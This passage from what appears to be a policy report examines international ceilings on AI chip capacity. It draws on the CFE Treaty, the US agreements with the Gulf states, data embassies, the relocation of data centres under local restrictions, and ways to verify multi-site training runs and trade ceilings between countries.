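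Linking sites also removes much of the protection gained by spreading chips within a country. By the earlier estimate, a government with a million H100-equivalents could finish a forbidden run in 29 days if it could use them all for one job. If the chips are at ten sites in different cities, the estimated loss from linking them raises this to 46 days. The government would have to install the software and get ten operators' staff to cooperate, which might take weeks, but it probably would not have to lay new cables.

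Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's newest method, could also make it harder for a single host country to stop a training run. In ordinary training, every group waits for the slowest, so a country that cuts the power to its site can halt the whole run, at least until the developer reorganises it. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the other sites would keep training. If one of eight equal sites went offline, the developer would lose an eighth of its computing power but keep its model, because every other site has a copy.

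### Counting linked sites together

An agreement could close the gap by counting all the chips that work on one model together, wherever they are. Let z(m,j) be the computing capacity in country j that works on model m at a given time. The rule would be:

the sum of z(m,j) over all countries j ≤ L

where L is the limit for any one model. If L were 100,000 H100-equivalents, a developer could use 10,000 in each of ten countries but not 100,000 in each. The sum has to include the sites that generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Otherwise, in the example with five countries, inspectors would count only a fifth of the chips.

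Counting sites together whenever a fast link joins them would be easier, since inspectors can see cables and network equipment. The American rule of November 2026 does something similar by adding up capacity in data centres that share work over a network. A link of 6,000 terabits a second needs about 120 pairs of fibres and hundreds of switches at each site, so a company could hardly hide it from inspectors inside the building. But this approach misses training methods that exchange data rarely. Google estimates that training a model with 5 billion parameters across eight data centres needs links of 0.84 gigabits a second with Decoupled DiLoCo, against 198 with ordinary training. A threshold low enough to cover Decoupled DiLoCo would count nearly all the world's data centres as one, because almost every data centre has a connection of 1 gigabit a second.

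A rule based on the model works at any link speed but requires inspectors to know much more:

- which customer is behind each large job
- whether the job updates a model, generates attempts for training or serves users
- where the job sends data and where it receives data from
- whether jobs in other countries belong to the same model, and how many chips they use

Network traffic alone would probably not reveal that a developer was training one model across several sites. Sending 2 terabytes every 5,000 seconds takes an average of 3.2 gigabits a second, or 0.8 with compression to 4 bits. Encrypted updates also look much like backup copies, and the developer could send the updates through a storage service in a third country so that no data passed directly between the training sites.

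The saved copies of the model would be better evidence. With the original DiLoCo, all sites have identical parameters at the start of every round. Inspectors in Norway and Brazil could each calculate a short fingerprint of the saved file and compare the two without seeing the model. If the fingerprints matched round after round, the sites would almost certainly be training the same model. This check fails if the copies are only approximately equal, as in Factored Gossip DiLoCo, because a fingerprint changes completely when a single parameter does. Inspectors would then have to compare the parameters themselves. Developers guard these closely, but might agree to a comparison in a data centre that both sides trust.

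The Norwegian inspectors cannot do this alone, because they see only the jobs in Norway. Host countries would have to report large jobs to a common body that could match them, and a country outside the agreement could still hide its part of a run. A cap on each user would need many of the same records. It would cover one developer that rents in ten countries but miss ten companies that jointly train a model, each within its own cap, so the agreement would also need the limit per model.

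Governments that do not trust each other with such records could instead assume that every site is linked and set the ceilings accordingly. To keep a run of 10²⁷ operations at 293 days even if ten countries combined their chips, they would have to lower each country's ceiling from 100,000 H100-equivalents to about 16,000. Inspectors would then only have to count chips, but every country would lose 84% of its allowance, even if it never meant to link its sites.

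## Host-country consent

The adapted CFE Treaty set a territorial ceiling of 220 tanks for Georgia. The ceiling alone would have done little to protect Georgia if all 220 tanks had been Russian and Russia had refused to remove them, so the treaty also had a rule on consent. Under the text published by the OSCE, a member's equipment could be on another member's territory only in conformity with international law, with the host's explicit consent or under a UN Security Council resolution. The host had to consent in advance, and its consent had to stay in effect.

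The rule was a response to Russian forces that had remained in Georgia and Moldova after the Soviet Union broke up. According to Lachowski, when Russia signed the treaty in Istanbul in 1999, it promised to reduce its heavy weapons in Georgia to the equivalent of one brigade by the end of 2000 and to close two bases there by mid-2001. Georgia would let Russia keep a temporary force at two other bases. Moldova, whose constitution declares it permanently neutral, gave up the right to host even temporary deployments.

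Russia removed its tanks and other weapons limited by the treaty from Moldova by the end of 2001, but a year later the status of the Georgian base at Gudauta was still unclear. Gudauta is in Abkhazia, where the separatist leaders wanted the Russians to stay. A consent rule therefore has to specify whose consent counts. The treaty required the consent of the state, even if someone else controlled the area around the base.

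### How consent worked with the ceilings

A host country and the country that sent equipment there were both responsible for keeping to the host's territorial ceiling, though the host was responsible for only the foreign equipment "that it permits to be present". If Germany had reached its ceiling of 4,704 tanks and the United States then brought in another 100 with Germany's approval, both countries would be in breach. But if Russia kept too many tanks in Georgia against Georgia's will, only Russia would be in breach.

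Each state had to report its own equipment and any foreign equipment it allowed in, so a tank stationed abroad should have appeared in two reports. These reports also served as the record of the host's consent. If a sender listed tanks at a foreign base and the host did not, the other members would know that something was wrong.

A host could not raise its ceiling just by consenting to more tanks, because other states also had a say in what it could accept. If a temporary deployment went more than 153 tanks over the ceiling, the Netherlands, which kept the treaty's official documents, had to call a conference of all the members. The host also had to accept extra inspections.

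An equivalent rule for AI chips would make both the United States and Norway answerable for Amazon's data centres in Norway. Governments would have to track what their companies build abroad, which few do now.

### What a host consents to

Foreign data centres are seldom built without the host country's consent. Companies ask for land and electricity, and governments compete to offer them tax holidays. The closest equivalent to an unwanted Russian base would be a data centre on a foreign military base that the host country wanted closed, or one that an occupying army had built. With ordinary commercial sites, the problem is that the host may later find that the site is not what it agreed to.

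| Consent to | How a host usually gives it now | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A building | Planning permission and a grid connection | The owner installs much faster chips |
| Foreign ownership | Approval of the investment, where the law requires it | The owner sells the site or another company buys the owner |
| Particular users | Usually not at all | The operator takes on a new customer |
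| Inspection | Ordinary tax and safety rules | The host or the owner refuses to admit inspectors |

Planning permission is a poor guide to computing capacity. If an owner replaces 13,200 H100s with the same number of GB300s, the site's capacity rises from 13,200 to 50,000 H100-equivalents. The owner would probably need a bigger grid connection, but not a new building. A treaty could require the host country to consent to a set number of H100-equivalents, so that the owner would need new consent before exceeding it.

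Some governments already control foreign ownership. Britain's National Security and Investment Act of 2021, for example, lets ministers block the purchase of companies that run sensitive data infrastructure. Far fewer governments control who uses the computing capacity. For its consent to users to be meaningful, a host country would have to require operators to report their large customers and to update those reports whenever the customers changed.

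Norway can decide for itself whether it wants a Chinese tenant in a Norwegian data centre, but if it could also refuse inspections, other countries could not check that it was within its ceiling. The CFE members dealt with this by committing, when they joined, to admit inspectors within agreed quotas. An agreement on chips would need the same commitment, and each host would need to write the inspectors' right of entry into its own law. Otherwise a foreign owner could argue in a local court that it had never agreed to let anyone in.

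### The US agreements with the Gulf states

The best real examples of negotiated hosting are in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, enough for about 3.6 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it and American companies would help run it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the computing resources as reserved for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. The two governments also promised to work together to check customers and prevent the chips from being diverted.

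The UAE thus consented to the buildings and accepted limits on who could use them. This is almost the reverse of the CFE rule, which protected a host from a powerful guest. Here the guest's government set the conditions, and the UAE accepted them because it wanted the chips.

The Commerce Department gave the first large approvals in November 2025, letting G42 and Humain, a company backed by the Saudi government, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). By the conversion used earlier, that is about 133,000 H100-equivalents each, more than two and a half times the basic allocation for a whole country under the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier the same day, according to a news report on the website of the American radio station KFGO, Humain had announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so its approval covered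 about 6% of the planned purchase.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", with BIS monitoring compliance, but did not describe the requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raises the possibility of publishing them as part of a clear roadmap for exports to the Gulf. It also predicts that the Gulf partnerships will set a precedent for other regions. Publication would matter even more in a treaty, because China could hardly rely on security terms that only the US and UAE governments had seen.

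#### The exemption of July 2026

In July 2026 the United States went much further for the UAE. Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), these recipients can receive advanced AI chips there without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors
- G42 and its affiliate Core42
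- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The rule sets no limit on quantity. Anyone in the UAE who is not on the list still needs a licence or has to apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on each application after consulting the State Department and the national security adviser. The final recipient and all end users of a shipment must be on the list.

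BIS justified the change partly by the UAE's export controls and the presence of an American export control officer there. In the rule, BIS also praised the UAE's role in the war with Iran and its investments in the United States, which it valued at over $1 trillion. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, likewise connects the decision to the UAE's growing importance in American policy towards Iran. Apparently, a country can gain access to chips by helping the United States in ways unrelated to how safely it would use them.

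The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. By then the companies must either become American or apply to keep their status. G42 is considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). It is unclear whether such a sale would be enough to make G42 American.

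If G42 became an American company, a limit based on headquarters would count its chips towards the United States instead of the UAE. The chips could all stay in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati government could still send soldiers into the building. A territorial limit would still count them towards the UAE.

Critics fear that Beijing could rent some of this capacity, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), an Italian newspaper analysis. The July rule leaves other controls on use in place, so the November 2026 licence requirement for large rentals to Chinese companies should also apply to G42. That addresses part of this concern, provided G42 knows who its customers are and reports them honestly.

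#### What exists so far

The campus is still far from its planned size. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in late October 2026 that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt part of the campus, should start operating before the end of the year. That would be enough for about 143,000 H100s.

Saudi Arabia has no exemption under the July rule, which covers only the UAE. In October, Humain agreed with Nvidia to add 84 megawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia, 50 of them for an American customer it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

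Both countries also depend on one supplier, Nvidia. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, warns that trouble at the company could complicate their plans. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that the United States could also come to rely on the Gulf for sites where it can expand quickly, while the Gulf states rely on American technology to diversify their economies.

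### Data embassies

A host country can also agree to give up some of its authority over a data centre. Under an agreement signed in 2017, Estonia keeps copies of important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg. Estonia's part of the site is protected much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials normally need Estonia's permission to enter. Such sites are often called data embassies. Estonia wanted one so that its government could keep running even if an enemy occupied the country or destroyed its computers.

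A 2018 law in Bahrain gave commercial customers a similar option. A foreign customer's data can be stored in a Bahraini data centre but remain subject to the law of the customer's own country. A 2025 draft law in Saudi Arabia, the Global AI Hub Law, would let foreign governments and companies use data centres there under foreign law, with different arrangements depending on who runs the site.

These laws respond to a concern that Brookings also points out, which is that host governments, even close allies, may have the power to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. A developer that keeps a valuable model abroad would want to prevent this, and a data embassy might protect the model's parameters, since they are data.

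Data embassies could, however, make an agreement on computing capacity harder to enforce. If local officials are not allowed to enter, inspectors who rely on the host's authority might not be able to either. The guest country would have to consent to inspection too. Chips in a data embassy should count towards the host's territorial ceiling, or governments could avoid the ceiling by giving large data centres embassy status.

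Legal protection is also weaker for chips than for records. Luxembourg would gain almost nothing by taking Estonia's copies, because they are valuable mainly to Estonia, but a site with 100,000 AI chips would be worth billions of dollars to any government that could run it. International law did not prevent the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, and a government desperate enough to break an agreement on AI would probably not be deterred by a data embassy's legal status.

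### If the host changes its mind

The CFE rule required a host's consent to remain in effect, so the host could withdraw it, but the forces could take years to leave. Russia handed over the last of its bases at Batumi and Akhalkalaki only in 2007, eight years after the Istanbul agreement.

A host country has more power over a data centre than Georgia had over a Russian base, because it can cut off the electricity. But it may not want to do so immediately if local hospitals and banks use the site. Suppose Norway withdraws its consent for a foreign-owned site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and gives the owner 90 days to close it. At 40% of peak speed, the chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. A long notice period helps customers, but it could also let a developer finish a forbidden training run.

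Different deadlines for different work would be better. The host could order the operator to stop large training runs immediately but let it keep running finished models for three months. The operator would have to tell the two apart, which it can probably do for a large training run in one place.

What happens next depends on what the host wants to remove or keep:

- **Customers** can move if they can find spare chips and, as Amazon's customers in the Gulf learned, if they have copies of their data elsewhere.
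- **Models** can leave the country within hours over a fast connection. A host that wanted a copy would have to act before the owner erased the files, and if the owner had encrypted them, it would also need the keys.
- **Chips** can leave by air. The owner of 100,000 H100s would have about 12,500 eight-chip servers, weighing roughly 1,600 tonnes, or about a dozen loads for large cargo aircraft. But it would need another site with enough power, and possibly American permission to send the chips there.

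Owners know all this before they build, so a host that often changed its mind would get few data centres. The UAE, which wants to sell AI services abroad, therefore has a strong reason to keep its word. But Brookings is right that once a large site exists, the cost of moving gives the host leverage over the site's owner. The host could demand higher taxes or a share of the computing capacity without formally withdrawing consent.

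#### Could the owner disable the chips first?

If a host country seems about to seize a site, the owner can cancel passwords, erase models and delete the software that manages the machines, all from abroad. This doesn't destroy the chips, so local engineers with physical access could replace the storage and install new software, though they might need weeks to get a large cluster working properly.

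Permanently disabling the chips from a distance is harder. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches, and argued that adding them would create a weakness for hackers to exploit. Staff at the site could destroy the hardware by hand, but they would risk arrest, and 400,000 H100s would be worth more than $12 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. An owner would be very reluctant to order their destruction while a settlement was still possible.

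A temporary lock would still be useful. If a government seized 400,000 H100-equivalents and could use them immediately, it would need about 73 days for a forbidden training run of 10²⁷ operations. If the lock kept the chips from working for the first 60 days, the total would be 133 days. To give other countries the same time without the lock, a treaty would have to lower the ceiling from 400,000 to about 220,000.

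The 60-day figure is an assumption, and nobody can be confident in it until engineers have tried to break the lock. Hosts may also object, because a remote lock would let the owner cut them off in an ordinary trade dispute. One compromise might be a lock that can be activated only if the host and the owner's government both approve, or if a treaty body finds that a seizure has taken place. But in a seizure the host would refuse, and the treaty body might take too long.

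### Consent compared with a ceiling

A consent requirement is most valuable to small host countries. Suppose a country has a territorial ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and foreign cloud providers install 95,000 before its own universities and companies are ready to build. This complies with the ceiling but leaves only 5,000 for local owners. If each large foreign site needed consent, the government could reserve half of the ceiling for local owners.

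A consent requirement does very little to restrain a host that wants as many chips as possible. The UAE has agreed to a campus that could hold about 3.6 million H100s, nine times the ceiling of 400,000 in the earlier example. The UAE's consent also does not protect its neighbours or others who might worry about what its government could do with the chips. They would need a ceiling that the host could not waive.

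The Gulf agreements also suggest that the supplier's permission has mattered more than the host's. The UAE wanted the chips throughout, while American policy changed. In November 2025 the United States approved up to 35,000 GB300s for G42, and eight months later it removed the quantity limit for G42 and the other approved recipients.

Once the chips are running, the host has more power over them than the supplier does. A treaty could use both kinds of power by requiring any large new site to have approval from the host, the owner's government and the country that controls the supply of chips. Each government would first check that the site fitted under the host's ceiling. The third approval works only while the supplier countries cooperate. If China stayed outside the agreement and made enough good chips to export in large numbers, a host that the United States had turned down could order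 them from China.

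## Whether capped capacity would move elsewhere

If a country at its ceiling turns away a data centre, the company will probably try to build it in another country. The agreement still works if that country has room under its own ceiling. If that country never signed, the chips go somewhere inspectors cannot visit. How often this would happen depends partly on what companies look for in a site.

### What decides where companies build

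For their study of a democratic coalition, Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model that estimates what the same 100-megawatt AI data centre would be worth in ten countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE and the United States. The model assumes that the owner is a large cloud company that pays from its own cash and replaces the chips every four years. It adds up twelve years of revenue, subtracts the costs of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes, and adds an estimate of the site's final value. It discounts later income by about 6% a year. The estimated value of an American site is roughly $10 billion.

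The model can then show how much of that value the owner would lose if something changed:

| Change to the American site | Value lost | Compared with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Opens 18 months late | $877 million | 162% |
| Opens a year late | $543 million | 100% |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million | 81% |
| The state withdraws its tax incentives | $338 million | 62% |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% of it passed on to buyers | $172 million | 32% |
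| Hot climate, so more power for cooling | $60 million | 11% |

A one-year delay costs more than 5% of the site's value, mainly because a new site of this size would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Cheap land and labour matter much less, because chips and other computing equipment make up 70–80% of the cost of building and cost about the same everywhere.

The ranking of countries depends heavily on speed. It takes about 22 months to get from project approval to the first running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE ranks first, with a site worth 3.5% more than an American one, and Germany ranks last. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second. A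 long war with Iran would put the UAE sixth if the war delayed building there by a year and raised insurance and construction costs.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the trends in their results are more reliable than any single figure. They have moderate to high confidence in their American timelines, but less in the others. For India's grid, they relied mostly on two projects by one company. They assume that a site earns the same in every country, although South Korean prices for renting chips were 23% higher than elsewhere when they checked. The model also discounts by whole years, which is why a six-month delay costs $353 million, well over half the cost of a full year's delay. Demand matters more than location, since 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%.

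#### What a ceiling would do

The model does not cover ceilings, but it has implications for them, because a full ceiling is a delay with no end date for a company that wants to build. An American site that opens a year late ranks behind sites in four other countries, so each of those four must be worth at least about 94% of an American site that opens on time. A company that a ceiling kept out of the United States could therefore build in Finland or Canada and lose at most about 6% of the value, while building nothing would lose all of it. New data centres should therefore go wherever there is room, and only a very large penalty would prevent this. The tax that President Trump has threatened on building abroad would have to take most of a site's value to do so.

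The model covers one site at a time, however, and a ceiling could send dozens of projects to the same few countries. Under the one-third limit tested earlier, the United States would be over the limit by 4.2 million H100-equivalents. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they need about 5,900 megawatts, or 59 sites of the size in the model. If many of these went to Finland, the wait for a grid connection there would grow and Finland's advantage would shrink. This has already happened around Frankfurt, where existing data centres have used up so much of the grid's capacity that Germany is now a worse place for new ones. Ceilings would therefore probably push capacity abroad more slowly than the single-site figures suggest.

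### Three places that restricted data centres

No country has had a ceiling on AI chips, but several places have restricted new data centres to protect their electricity supply.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, had only 10 megawatts of capacity at the start of 2021, according to w.media's *Johor*. By February 2024 the total was more than 1,500 megawatts, including sites under construction or in early planning, according to the research firm DC Byte (2024). Operating capacity grew by an average of 145% a year between 2019 and 2024, according to White & Case's *What is propelling Malaysia's data centre boom?*. That is about 88-fold growth in five years, though from almost nothing.

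DC Byte and White & Case both credit Singapore's pause for Johor's growth, but neither estimates how much of that growth it caused. iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* reports that Singapore had been adding roughly 150 megawatts a year. Three years at that rate comes to 450 megawatts, less than a third of Johor's 1,500, and some of the overflow went to the Indonesian island of Batam. The pause could have displaced more than 450 megawatts, because Singapore might have grown faster once the AI boom began.

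Johor also had cheap land and electricity, and Malaysian officials courted investors. Chinese companies were another important source of demand. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (Chai, 2026) estimates that Chinese work in Malaysia's data centres may match or exceed American work. Many Chinese companies rented computing capacity there because they could not import the best chips. Johor thus gained demand from both Singapore's limits on buildings and Washington's limits on chips. Singapore's limits still have some effect. In August 2026 the rating agency Fitch expected much of the demand that Singapore could not meet to shift to Johor, according to Business Today's *Singapore's Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

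**Dublin** has had an effective moratorium on new grid connections since 2021. The evidence of relocation comes mostly from people who wanted the restriction lifted. An industry group, Digital Infrastructure Ireland, said that tens of billions of euros of investment were going to other countries, according to RTÉ's *Call for clarity on Ireland's data centre policy*. The grid operator EirGrid, which had imposed the restriction, also warned that projects could leave, according to Data Center Dynamics' *EirGrid warns Irish government mass exodus of data centers possible*, but its warning doesn't show how many did.

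Data centres' share of Irish electricity demand still rose from 5% in 2015 to 22%, according to a Barclays study described in The Irish Times' *Ireland’s data centre appeal fading due to pressure on electricity grid* (2025). Companies with existing connections could presumably keep filling their buildings. Barclays attributes the stalled growth to the moratorium, but also to planning delays, court challenges and the lack of major grid upgrades. Not all the demand went abroad. The Irish Times' *What the world can learn from Ireland’s battle to power data centres* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Irish regulator saw a potential need for about 5,800 more megawatts for data centres. The regulator reopened the grid that month, on the condition that large sites match their grid connection with generating capacity on site or nearby.

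Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer suddenly stopped new data centres in 2019. The property company CBRE reports in *Demand for AI and data processing is growing exponentially* that developers and investors turned to other European markets. The pause ended in 2020, but stricter rules followed. By April 2026 Amsterdam had fallen to fifth place among Europe's main data centre cities, with 182 megawatts under construction and 250 planned, according to Cushman & Wakefield (2026).

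A pause of about a year can hardly explain all of this. Amsterdam is also short of grid capacity and building land. Some of the growth also stayed in the Netherlands. Since January 2024 the country has banned new data centres that both cover more than 10 hectares and draw at least 70 megawatts, except at a few places in two northern municipalities, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch data center market*. An industry association expects at least seven very large sites in the country.

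Johor is the clearest case of relocation, probably because it welcomed data centres and was a short drive from the restricted area. All three restrictions applied to buildings or grid connections, so a company could still install faster chips at a site it already had. A ceiling in H100-equivalents would count those chips, so the company would have less reason to stay.

### Thailand after the American rule of November 2026

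The American rule of November 2026 applies directly to chips, but it requires a licence rather than setting a ceiling. Thailand, one of the five countries it names, had planned data centres worth 750 billion baht, according to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026). On the day the rule took effect, an unnamed source in the Thai technology industry, cited in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026), predicted that operators might delay or revise projects, especially those that depend on Chinese customers. The source also expected American cloud providers to gain, because they can avoid the licence. The Bank of Thailand expected only a limited impact, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026).

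Lenders have reacted faster than builders. *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026) reports that international banks and private lenders are delaying loans for Asian data centres and asking borrowers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to prove that they hold American export licences. Investors in Johor have become more selective but have not left, according to a property consultant quoted in the Straits Times article *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). In the same article, one anonymous source based in Shanghai guessed that up to half of the capacity already under contract for the future in Southeast Asia might never appear.

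It is too early to know whether any of these projects will move to another country. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that Chinese owners or tenants account for more than 45% of data centre capacity in both Thailand and Malaysia, and says it is unclear whether the tenants will find a replacement. Moving to Brazil or Japan would not help them much, because large rentals of American chips to Chinese companies need a licence in any foreign country. By contrast, if Thailand had a ceiling and its neighbours did not, the same companies could build in a neighbouring country.

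### New chips and installed chips

New chips are much easier to send to another country than chips that are already running. A manufacturer can ship new ones to Norway as easily as to Texas. Installed chips earn nothing while they are being moved, so a two-month move would cost the owner of a new 100-megawatt site almost $400 million in revenue. An owner would rarely move chips just because a country or region had reached its ceiling, since the chips already there would be legal.

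A ceiling can change how the world's capacity is distributed even if no one moves existing chips. Suppose a country with 75% of the total reaches its ceiling and the world's capacity then doubles. If all the growth takes place elsewhere, the country's share falls to 37.5%. Chips also last only a few years, so owners regularly have to decide where to put the replacements.

Installed chips would move if the parties set a ceiling below what a country already had, or lowered it later. The owners would then have to remove some chips, and a buyer in a country outside the agreement might pay well for them. During the CFE Treaty negotiations, the Soviet Union similarly moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. Other governments objected, and in 1991 the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert some of them.

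Once the treaty was in force, states could no longer deal with an excess this way. The adapted text published by the OSCE also lets states eliminate equipment above their national ceilings only by approved methods, such as destroying tanks, converting them to civilian use or putting them on display. An agreement on chips could require owners to destroy surplus chips or send them to a member country with room under its ceiling. It would also need to count chips from a date before the negotiations began. Otherwise, companies would have good reason to ship chips out during the talks.

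### Moving within an agreement and out of it

If Norway has reached its ceiling and Brazil has not, a company does nothing wrong by building in Brazil instead. Brazil's inspectors count the chips, and the total for all members stays within the sum of their ceilings. Governments that want to spread capacity among countries might welcome the move.

Chips that go to a country outside the agreement add to the world's total and escape inspection. Let D be the capacity that companies would install in the member countries without any ceilings, and W the sum of the ceilings. If D is larger than W, the ceilings keep out D − W. Let λ be the share of this that companies build in non-member countries instead. Then:

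- extra capacity outside the agreement = λ × (D − W)
- total from both = W + λ × (D − W)

For illustration, suppose D is 10 million H100-equivalents and W is 6 million. The last column uses the earlier formula for T and assumes that one non-member hosts all the extra chips and uses them for a single training run.

| Share that moves outside (λ) | Extra capacity outside | Total | Time for a run of 10²⁷ operations outside |
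|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 6 million | – |
| 25% | 1 million | 7 million | 29 days |
| 50% | 2 million | 8 million | 15 days |
| 100% | 4 million | 10 million | 7 days |

At 25%, the ceilings still cut the total by 3 million. That would slow AI development in general, but it would not prevent the training of a forbidden system, because the non-member could train one in a month with no inspectors present. Nobody knows what λ would be for AI chips, but Singapore's experience suggests that it could be high for a small group of members with a willing neighbour outside.

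#### Non-member countries

A country outside the agreement would have a strong commercial reason to stay out. It could host the computing capacity that members had to turn away, and gain tax revenue and leverage in return. But it would need electricity, a fast approval process and chip owners who believed their chips would be safe there. The UAE attracted a lot of capacity with these advantages, but war quickly made it a riskier location.

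Most of the likely builders come from a few countries. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, so if the United States were a member, it could forbid them to build in non-member countries. It could not stop a company based in a non-member country from buying chips unless it controlled the supply.

#### Orbit and the open sea

A data centre in orbit is not on any country's territory, so a territorial ceiling would not cover it. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 in November 2025, and larger companies have plans for more. An agreement could count the chips towards the ceiling of the state that registers the satellite, since that state keeps jurisdiction over it under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Similarly, it could count chips on a ship towards the ceiling of the country whose flag the ship flies. But shipowners often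 choose flags from countries with light rules, and satellite owners might do the same. Counting the chips towards the ceiling of the country where the owner has its headquarters would make this less attractive.

For now, scale is a bigger obstacle than law to putting computing capacity in orbit. Running 100,000 H100s there would take about 140 megawatts of solar power, several hundred times what the International Space Station's panels produce, and huge radiators to shed the heat. Other states can also see every launch, but inspecting the chips once they are in orbit would be very difficult, so governments would have to count them before launch.

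### How to keep capacity inside an agreement

#### Wide membership

An agreement needs only the countries that already host many chips and those that could host many more within two or three years. According to the model, Finland, Canada, India and the UAE matter more than countries with far larger economies but slow grids. China matters because it has many chips and can make its own.

Hosts such as India will want something in return for joining, because accepting a ceiling means giving up business. The obvious offer is a ceiling well above their current capacity. In India's case, this would make the other members somewhat less secure, but more secure than if India had no ceiling and no inspectors. Members could also promise a reliable supply of chips.

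#### Control of the chip supply

Members that make chips can refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement. A refusal can take effect quickly, as it did when Nvidia suspended shipments after the American rule. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly suggest that a coalition of democracies could use export rules to favour members and steer new data centres to them. They think such rules would last longer if allies negotiated them together than if Washington imposed them alone, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

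Supply controls are much stronger if China joins, because any chip maker outside the agreement can sell to non-members. Garcia Herrero says two leading Chinese chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55% to 75% below an H100. A non-member that bought them would need two to four times as many chips for the same processing power, and China cannot yet make enough for itself. For now, a supply agreement without China would still slow non-members down considerably. But this effect would weaken as Chinese factories improved, and the members' refusal to sell would give Chinese chip makers more customers.

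#### Tradable ceilings

Some members will reach their ceilings while others remain well below theirs. If the ceilings can never change, members that have reached them have a reason to leave the agreement, and companies have a reason to consider building outside it. The states in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) faced a similar problem, because nobody in 1999 could know where tanks would be needed ten years later.

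Under the adapted CFE Treaty, a state could raise its territorial ceiling only if one or more others lowered theirs by the same total number in the same category of weapons. The states lowering their ceilings had to tell all the members that they agreed. If a state lowered its ceiling without such a deal, no other state gained the right to raise its own, so the permitted total fell permanently. States had to announce changes at least 90 days ahead.

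Each ceiling could also rise only by a limited amount in each five-year period. For tanks, the limit was 40 tanks or 20% of the ceiling, whichever was greater, but never more than 150 tanks. Luxembourg could have raised its territorial ceiling from 143 tanks to 183, and Poland from 1,730 to 1,880. A larger increase needed the consent of every other member.

These rules would suit AI chips fairly well. If Norway wanted room for another 100,000 H100-equivalents, it could ask Brazil to lower its ceiling by the same amount, and the total would not change. The ninety-day wait is short compared with the two years it takes to build a data centre. Brazil might want payment, and by the model's figures a company could afford to pay about half a billion dollars to avoid a year's wait for a 100-megawatt site. Such payments would give countries with few chips a good reason to join.

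One difficulty with trading is that a rich country could buy so much extra allowance that its government could seize a dangerous number of chips, which territorial ceilings are meant to prevent. A limit on increases, like the one in the CFE treaty, would address this well. If a ceiling of 400,000 chips could rise by no more than 20% in five years, it would reach at most 480,000, and the host would then need 61 days instead of 73 to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations on seized chips.

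Countries would also sell room under their ceilings that they never meant to use. If Brazil had a ceiling of 200,000 H100-equivalents and expected to host only 50,000, it could sell 100,000 to Norway without giving up any capacity it expected to host. The permitted total would not change, but the world would have more chips. Negotiators could reduce such sales by setting the original ceilings closer to what each country was likely to host, or limit their effect by cancelling part of the room in every sale. Either would make joining less attractive to the countries that had hoped to sell.

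Trading also cannot help once every ceiling has been reached. The price of permitted capacity would then rise, and so would the incentive to build in a country outside the agreement, so members would still have to control where new chips went.

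## Counting chips where they stand

To keep chips from leaking to non-members, governments have to know where the chips are. What else they have to know depends on the kind of limit:

| Limit | What inspectors must know | How fast it can change | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial ceiling | How many chips of each type are in the country | Days or weeks, by truck or aircraft | A count in the building |
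| Owner cap | Who owns each chip, in every country | A day, by contract | Sales records and company accounts |
| User cap | Who runs each chip, in every country | Minutes | Operators' customer records |

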